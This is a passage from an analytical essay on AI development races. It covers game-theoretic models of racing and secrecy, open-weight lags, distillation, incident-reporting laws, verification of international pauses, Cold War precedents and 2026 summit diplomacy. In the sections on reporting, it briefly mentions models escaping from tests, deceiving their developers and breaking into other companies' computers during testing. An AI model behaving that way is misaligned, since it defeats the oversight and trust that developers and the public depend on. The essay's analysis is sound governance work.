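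Total ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't a real option, because a company that trains an AI soon learns how capable it is. The company can still decide whether to tell its rivals. In this model, telling them tends to reduce the danger when hostility is moderate, and to increase it when hostility is high and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, an effect the model leaves out.

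In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a state with a lower score can still win. The chance of this depends on the race's *decisiveness*, *m*. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 2 and an 88% chance if *m* is 20.

In their main example, which has an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Above that, private knowledge is safer. Luck makes states that know they are level much more careful, because cutting precautions no longer guarantees victory. It has less effect on states that don't know each other's position, because the winner is usually well ahead anyway.

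Emery-Xu and his co-authors therefore recommend openness about capabilities early on, when progress is unpredictable, and secrecy near the end. That advice depends on the assumptions that there are only two states, that both know how decisive the race is, and that whatever they learn about each other is true. It also depends on neither state being able to bluff, spy or choose what to reveal.

Real states do bluff, as Soviet leaders did in the late 1950s when they exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up. Instead it hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and his co-authors suggest that credible information might have prevented this race. But the United States learned the true figures in 1961 and still went on to have more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of being behind can't have been its only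 motive. The example also gives little evidence of whether either side cut precautions, because it concerns how many missiles each built.

AI companies already know a lot about one another, because anyone can test a released model. The best model changes often, which suggests that luck still matters and that this openness does little harm. But if AI starts to speed up its own development, a small lead could become decisive, and evidence that two labs were evenly matched would be more dangerous. Proof that superintelligence is possible could also encourage racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes states more willing to pause.

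Hiding capabilities from everyone would also leave governments unable to tell when they need to act. A developer could partly avoid this problem by reporting its capabilities to a regulator in confidence, so that rivals would not find out that they were close.

### Open methods and shorter leads

Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that sharing methods could make the last stage of a race more dangerous. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front and the leader will have less time to spare. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and nobody can start on it until the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can build it and still come first, but one with a month's lead can't. A precaution that makes the system much slower causes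 the same problem. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without precautions.

Bostrom also gives reasons for openness. Outsiders who can examine a system may notice dangers that its developers missed. He thinks outside scrutiny helps safety more than performance, because it is easier to fool yourself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Openness could also reduce enmity. Developers who expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry.

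That second benefit depends on rivals believing that the sharing will continue. OpenAI's founders presented openness as a way to stop a small group from controlling AI. But when the company released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the training method from its technical report, citing "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Bostrom had foreseen this difficulty, that a developer isn't really committed to openness if it can stop sharing once AI becomes powerful.

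Shorter leads might not be so bad. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a bitter and fairly capable laggard becomes less reckless when it catches up. A lead is also worth less if rivals can quickly copy it, so developers have less reason to compete for it, just as Gan's labs raced less hard when the contest was less decisive. Open methods therefore reduce both the leader's spare time and its reward for hurrying. Losing the spare time matters most if the leader would have used it for safety.

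Open-weight models are the largest test of Bostrom's argument, but an imperfect one, because weights are the finished product and don't show how to make it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data details that the standard definition of open source requires.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, became public on 4 November, it matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures count only closed models that the public can use, so the leading labs' lead may be longer.

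Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model is further behind in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar work.

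So far, open-weight models haven't eliminated the leading labs' advantage. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says they are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A leading lab could pause for six weeks, as Anthropic has done, without falling behind any downloadable model, though its American rivals with closed models are not as far behind.

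Open weights would matter more in a long pause, because if the leading labs all stopped for a year, open developers might reach the same point within months and then pass it. Open weights also limit how long a company can keep a dangerous ability under control. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind on hacking, and notes that users can remove their safeguards. A company that restricts a model with new hacking skills may therefore give defenders about half a year to prepare. Systems built from the same weights may also share a hidden flaw, as Bostrom warned, so having many developers doesn't guarantee varied designs.

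### Copying through distillation

A company can lose part of its lead without publishing anything. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anyone who sells access to a model gives rivals this opportunity. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

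People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. An American official told Reuters in November that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors. Neither side is neutral, because American labs want tighter restrictions on their Chinese competitors and Chinese labs want credit for their own research.

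The answer affects how much a pause by American labs would achieve. A developer that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it would slow down soon after the leaders did, while one that progresses mainly through its own research would keep going. If Washington's view is right, American companies could therefore slow down for longer than their lead suggests without being overtaken, though people who cite distillation as a reason for American labs to hurry rarely draw that conclusion.

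Fear of distillation also gives companies a reason to disclose less. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's full reasoning from users. Hiding it kept rivals from training on it, but also kept outside researchers from checking it for signs of deception.

A leader can also agree to share some of its knowledge if a laggard gives up a different kind of technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution* and find that rivals can sometimes keep it without anyone enforcing it. Unlike publishing everything, this lets the leader stop sharing if the laggard breaks its promise.

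### Sharing safety techniques

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers also have a selfish reason to share these techniques, since a disaster caused by a rival could harm them directly or bring strict new rules for the whole industry.

However, some safety techniques also improve the product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, so it could learn goals that are hard to write down. The same approach later helped turn language models into popular chatbots. It made models more helpful and better behaved, but also gave companies a more valuable product to compete over.

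Developers may also respond to a safer technique by taking more risk elsewhere, as competitors do in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and in Gan's model. Economists call this *risk compensation*.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a model in which companies trade safety against performance. Small improvements in safety may fail to reduce the danger, because companies respond by building more powerful systems. But a company that is already building the most powerful system it can cannot respond this way, so any improvement reduces the danger. Sharing safety techniques may therefore help most with the least cautious developers. The group thinks a safety breakthrough is very unlikely to leave the world in more danger.

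Shared techniques may therefore help less than expected, but that is a poor reason to keep them secret. A lab that withheld a useful technique would leave its rivals' current models more dangerous, and it could not be confident that they would respond by building less powerful ones.

### Reporting incidents and publishing risk assessments

Sharing risk assessments helps with the unilateralist's curse, because a developer that sees its rivals' higher estimates of a danger may realise that its own is too low. Incident reports can also correct a mistake that all the developers share, which averaging their estimates can't do.

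But a company that reports problems when others don't may put itself at a disadvantage. If it admits that a model escaped from a test, competitors can use the admission against it, while a company that hides the same problem looks safer. A law that makes every company report removes part of this disadvantage.

California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within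 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. It would probably exclude the near misses that other developers most need to hear about, such as when a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, as several did in 2026, but nobody is hurt.

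The reports also go to state officials and are exempt from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but a rival whose model has the same fault might need the details within days. Companies can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information from the published documents. Those exceptions are reasonable, but the details of how a company tested its model may be both commercially valuable and necessary for checking the results.

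Requiring companies to follow their published rules can also encourage them to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. It gave a different reason, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision. But any company's lawyers would now prefer a flexible framework to a strict one.

The evidence that disclosure has changed what developers do is modest. OpenAI's governance framework again addresses harmful manipulation, which suggests that a disclosure rule can affect what a company says it assesses, though not how well it tests. There is no clear public case of a company delaying a launch because of something the law required it to publish.

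News of a real incident seems to have had more effect. The Hugging Face breach helped persuade Amodei, the head of a rival company, to call for a slowdown, and three other developers disclosed intrusions of their own after it became known. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that one company's bad news can make others look for the same problem. The breach also hit an outside company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long.

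Publishing too much or too early can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. A report explaining exactly how a model escaped from a test could be misused in the same way. Developers could first send the details to others likely to have the same fault, then publish them once everyone has had time to fix it.

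Confidential access can also overcome some of the limits that competition places on publishing. Evaluators who work inside a company can check its tests without revealing its methods to rivals, although the public then has to trust their judgement. Sharing incident reports between the United States and China is harder, because each government may suspect the other of using them to find weaknesses. The reports would also need enough detail to be useful without revealing how the models work.

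## How agreements between rivals could restore caution

Even if developers disclose more, each can still decide alone how fast to go. An agreement between rivals can change that decision. They can share the gains from AI, so each has less to lose if another wins and they are less hostile to each other. They can merge projects, so fewer teams compete. They can also adopt common safety standards, so nobody gets ahead by dropping a precaution, or accept enforceable limits on the pace of development.

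In the basic model of a race, merging teams and lowering enmity are interchangeable, because safety depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. With a maximum capability of 1, the danger from five teams with an enmity of 1 is 80%. It falls to 50% if they merge into two teams or if their enmity falls to 0.4. OpenAI offered something like a merger in 2018, when it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that came close to AGI before it did. But mergers concentrate power, and competition law may forbid them.

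Standards and speed limits leave the temptation to hurry in place, so somebody may have to enforce them.

### Which game the rivals are playing

The need for enforcement depends on what a developer would gain by hurrying while its rival is careful. These are one developer's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 4 | 0 |
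| **Developer hurries** | 3 in an assurance game, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the assurance game, a developer wants to be careful if its rival is. If it thinks the rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects a payoff of 4*p* from caution and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from hurrying, so it chooses caution when *p* is above two thirds. Talking to each other and keeping small promises might give both sides that much confidence.

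Trust can't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so the agreement needs a penalty for violations. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty above 2 makes caution the best choice against a cautious rival, and a penalty above 4 makes it the best choice against any rival. A penalty between 2 and 4 turns the dilemma into an assurance game, so the two sides still have to trust each other.

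It isn't obvious which game AI companies are in. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed (Fudenberg and Koh quote both). These statements fit either game, because companies in both games prefer mutual caution to a mutual race. It would be more revealing to know whether either company would secretly carry on if it knew that the others had stopped.

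Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each one changes a number in this calculation:

- **High trust** raises *p*.
- **Shared upside** raises the 4 that both get from mutual caution.
- **Low exposure** raises the 0 that a careful developer gets when its rival hurries.
- **Low advantage** reduces the 3 or 5 that a developer gets by exploiting a careful rival.
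- **Shared downside** reduces the 2 that both get from a mutual race.

In the assurance game, raising the payoff to a careful developer whose rival races from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence it needs in the rival's caution from two thirds to a half. Cooperation is harder when developers are close competitors, because each gains more by exploiting a careful rival when the two are level. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a developer that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later, but very rapid AI progress could leave no time to retaliate.

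Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that companies can be careful to different degrees, and that a vague agreement doesn't give them a clear standard to uphold. A company may also break an agreement unintentionally because it didn't foresee the consequences of spending little on safety. They compare the American nuclear industry, whose operators inspect one another through an institute that a government regulator can back with sanctions, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which has no such backing. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation.

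### Sharing the winnings

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a profit-sharing pledge to the basic model. The winner gives a fraction τ of its enormous profits to good causes. Firms may value these donations less than their own profits, and each firm's *donation enmity*, *d*, measures how much less, from 0 (donating is as good as keeping the money) to 1 (donating is as bad as a disaster). The pledge multiplies the enmity between firms by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*), because they now compete for a smaller private prize.

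Suppose two firms know each other's capability, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 0.5. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 23%. If the winner pledges half its profits and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the chance of disaster to 13%. In the model, pledging all profits reduces the chance of disaster to zero. Each firm then gets 1 − *d*, compared with an expected payoff of 0.58 from racing, so both gain if *d* is below about 0.42.

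Even a firm that knows it is ahead may want to sign. Suppose *d* is 0.2 and the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6. A pledge of 45% makes its rival so much less desperate to overtake that the leader can take every precaution, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.91. Bova and his co-authors find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous.

Any competitor can block the pledge by refusing to sign. A winner might also become powerful enough to ignore its promise. The model assumes that the firms can divide the prize. This is realistic for profits but much less so for military superiority, so the idea suits companies better than states.

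### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* considers when two governments would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. The answer depends on *C*, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. At the paper's 15% risk from racing, its formulas give these thresholds for evenly matched states:

| Situation | *C* at which each pauses if the other does | *C* at which each pauses even if the other races |
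|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A safe loser gets 30% of the value of winning | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but a lead matters less | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the winner takes everything, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below 1.6 and an assurance game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, neither needs an agreement. A government that thought the harm from losing control would be five times the benefit of winning would therefore pause if it believed its rival would too.

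When rivals are unequal, the weaker one may race even if it trusts the other to pause. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning. More trust won't help here, so an agreement would have to offer the laggard something in return for pausing or stop it from racing.

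The paper argues that governments' estimates of *C* are rising, and cites expert warnings, opinion polls and official action since 2023. This is weak evidence, because people give up little by endorsing a warning. One of the actions it cites is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The threat of a renewed race

Governments in that model decide only once, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can keep responding to each other, so they can enforce an agreement themselves. They agree to develop at the safe speed, *g*, and to race from then on if either goes faster. This threat sustains permanent restraint if both firms prefer restraint to a mutual race and the danger is low enough for the threat to be credible.

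The threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. If rivals see a model only after a delay of *L*, a firm that cheats by developing at full speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before anyone can respond, and keeps that lead in the race that follows. If *g* is ½, a six-month delay gives the firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

The agreement can survive a longer delay when the hazard is higher. With the earlier cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, restraint fails at any delay if the hazard is below 0.5 and survives any delay if it is above 1. Between these cutoffs, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that, if the firms' discount rate is 3, the agreement can survive a delay about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies could shorten the delay by revealing progress before release.

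Faster detection can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can't restart once they stop, and find that faster detection tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. At intermediate levels of trust, this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, although even faster detection restores it.

### What Cold War rivals managed

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated most easily when neither had much to gain by cheating. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, official messages took hours to get through, and the next year the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. Neither wanted a misunderstanding to start a nuclear war, so the agreement needed no inspectors.

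American officials had been willing to discuss their coded warhead locks because both sides wanted to prevent unauthorised launches. That shared interest led to a formal agreement in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify each other of accidents that could lead to nuclear war. Each government decided for itself which improvements it needed. Sharing the general idea of a lock was also much safer than sharing its design, which might have helped an enemy defeat it.

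Nuclear tests were a harder case, because a country that tested in secret could improve its weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how talks on a complete ban stalled in early 1963, partly over inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't end the arms race, and both countries conducted more tests after it than before.

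The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen when cheating is tempting and nobody can check for it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged it in 1992.

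Biological facilities were hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. Daley places AI data centres between the two because they are conspicuous but can serve research, commercial products and military work at once.

### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors have several things to look for:

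- **Chips.** Governments could track them from the factory, and chips could report their own location. A cheat who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.
- **Data centres.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images, suppliers' records, cameras and inspections. Inspectors could also check building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.
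- **Training runs.** Monitors could compare declared runs with chip logs and power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends separating AI chips from other computers, which would confuse the power readings, and from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might learn secrets.
- **Staff and models.** Auditors could work inside companies, and whistleblowers could report violations that no sensor would detect.

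According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware and a jointly verified data centre that could check sensitive information without revealing it. Rules for AI in weapons and mobile devices would be much harder to verify. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the United States and China needn't wait for new technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to their main AI companies. This approach would be quicker but would also reveal the most information.

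A party to the agreement could cheat by spreading training across many small data centres, which would be hard to identify by satellite. Chip records and whistleblowers might still expose the cheating. Better algorithms could also make it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power than the agreement allowed. Limits on what models can do would be even harder to enforce while tests lag behind capabilities, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods suggests that a slowdown might let the tests catch up.

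Better monitoring doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to reach. Daley describes a loop in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes designing monitoring systems that reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. Experts from several countries spent two decades testing methods for what became the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, and AI experts could likewise start similar work before governments agree on any limits.

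### How much time a cheat would need

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to draw level, twice its original lag, because it had made most of its progress by learning from the leader, which has now stopped. But both countries keep acquiring chips, so a follower that starts cheating later can move faster:

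| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to draw level | Detection rate needed per month | Do both gain from the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | No |

The detection rates needed to deter cheating are low because a country that cheats has a lot to lose if it is caught. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating undetected, and 1 from the race that follows if the other side catches it. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, the same as cooperating. Inspectors can therefore deter a violation even if they would probably miss it. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success, so a cautious rival might insist on more monitoring.

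As the warning time shrinks, the necessary monitoring becomes more expensive, until it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

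Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario and chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. In this example, the leader would still finish first if it restarted on schedule, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The general problem is more convincing than the dates, because a pause that lets both sides keep adding chips gives each side less warning every month. Limiting the growth in computing power would slow that loss.

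### Would cheating, outsiders or recklessness defeat an agreement?

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that cheating should be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is the better choice. This is a lower standard than the nearly perfect verification that people who expect rivals to cheat often assume is necessary. Wagman suggests that the two countries agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, instead of negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of AI development.

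The objection is harder to answer if the leader can't credibly threaten to restart development when a rival cheats. In Gan's underlying scenario, where the dangers are much greater, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than join that race, so a rival could cheat without fearing a restart. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race safe enough. Until then, an agreement would need another penalty, such as the loss of trade or access to chips.

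An agreement among allies alone could make matters worse if outsiders kept racing. Gan tests rules that slow only the leader. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if a rival is racing, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when the rival can catch up with very dangerous systems of its own. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, devoted partly to safety research, lowers the global chance to 29%, compared with 27% if the rival pauses too. Allies could therefore achieve a lot with an early, limited pause, but not with one that lasted until their rival overtook them.

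These favourable figures assume that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other side. If it doesn't, the chance of catastrophe even with a two-year mutual pause is 79%, not 7%. The allies would then need to bring the outsider in or help make its systems safer. Excluding the outsider could also make it more hostile. In the basic model, merging five teams with an enmity of 0.5 into two blocs lowers the danger as long as enmity stays below 1.25. The model's maximum is 1, so the merger helps even if the blocs become bitter enemies. But the calculation leaves out war and sabotage, which may be the main dangers of dividing the world into two blocs.

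*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a reason to expect safety cooperation to make developers take less risk, although some of the models in earlier sections predict that they might take more. If safety research advances faster, firms can develop faster without danger, so they give up less by holding back. With a constant hazard of 0.6 and the earlier profit figures, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5, so racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

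The predictions differ because safer technology can make deployment more attractive, while faster safety research can reduce what developers lose by holding back. Negotiators could favour the second effect by making help with safety conditional on a limit on the pace of development. In Gan's example, the follower matches the leader's safety research for as long as both comply, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. In Gan's simulation, if this cuts the risk of cooperating by about a third, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

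## What international cooperation on AI has achieved

Governments and AI companies have made international promises about safety since 2023, so we can compare the theory of agreements with what has happened. For each effort, we can ask what the parties agreed, whether anyone can check that they kept their word, and whether any developer changed a decision because of it. The last question is the hardest to answer, since companies rarely say they made a decision because of an international agreement.

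### Summits and company promises

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Later summits drew more countries but, after Seoul, had less to do with safety:

| Summit | What the participants agreed | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and scientists should report on the evidence | Whether the report appears |
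| Seoul, May 2024 | Companies would publish safety frameworks and stay within their own risk limits | Whether a framework exists, but rarely whether the company follows it |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable | Almost nothing |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Countries should spread the benefits of AI, and companies would share data on its use and test models in more languages | Whether the data appear |

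The United States and China, despite their rivalry, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which said the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It did not require companies to do anything. At the Paris summit, China signed the statement but the United States and Britain refused, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Delhi declaration, but it was voluntary and contained little that could slow developers down.

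Developers promised more at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies, and later 20, agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. By the end of 2025, the testing group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The other eight included Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

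The deadline seems to have mattered for some of the companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. xAI's was only a draft, and the company finished it in August, about three months later than it had said it would. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't be the reason they did.

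When a company publishes its framework, outsiders can read its rules but can't easily tell whether it follows them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety information. Google said it had kept its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement.

The Seoul promise also gave companies little confidence in one another. It contains no exception for a developer whose rivals are careless, yet Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all since changed their own rules to take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment in February 2026 because it couldn't count on others to be as careful, although its main American competitors had signed the same promise at Seoul. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, so a company that changes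 its rules could argue that it still complies. But if a company can redefine its promise whenever it likes, the promise gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

### Joint testing and shared evidence

The Bletchley summit had more effect through the institutes that governments set up to test AI models. Britain turned an existing taskforce into one, and the United States created its own. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of these institutes. China isn't a member, so the network's joint tests don't involve both the United States and China, whose rivalry worries governments most.

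In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. In a later exercise, testers compared two models across ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. This work should make risk assessment more reliable. If the wording of a question can change a model's score, a company in a hurry can choose the wording that makes its model look safest, and a shared method makes that harder. But the models in these exercises were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

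In late 2024 the American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the companies their findings before launch. The British testers found that publicly known methods could routinely get round Sonnet's safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway, as other developers had done with models that had the same weakness.

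Better evidence of an effect comes from 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that American testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them to take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said that a weakness the two institutes found had led it to restructure its safeguards against misuse. In both cases, government testers changed what a developer did, and American companies let a foreign government's institute look for faults in their systems. The companies gave up little, though, because the repairs were quick or made the product more secure.

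The *International AI Safety Report*, which also began at Bletchley, influences developers less directly because it makes no policy recommendations. It gives governments a common account of the evidence, which could help negotiators who would otherwise argue about whether a danger exists. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed it. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

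European law has more force than any of these efforts. The AI Act covers twenty-seven countries, and the European Commission can demand information from developers and fine them. OpenAI resumed assessing harmful manipulation in a document written partly to meet European rules, which suggests that shared rules can affect which risks a company assesses. But EU members had already agreed to make laws together, and the United States and China have no similar agreement.

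### The United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes recent engagement between the two countries as having "yielded little other than frustration".

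Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Trump confirmed that guardrails and sales of Nvidia's H200 chips had been on the agenda, which The Next Web called more of a procedural signal than a substantive announcement. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. But Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders signed nothing on guardrails and that the licensed chips still weren't shipping in September.

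Officials resumed talks that month as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Linking AI to trade gets senior officials' attention, but a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could then interrupt the safety talks. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

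When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line before the leaders met, but the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026)). On 26 September, the two governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought its working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

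The governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference could matter if one side thinks the talks cover only future systems and the other wants to discuss models already in use.

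#### What the incident channel could do

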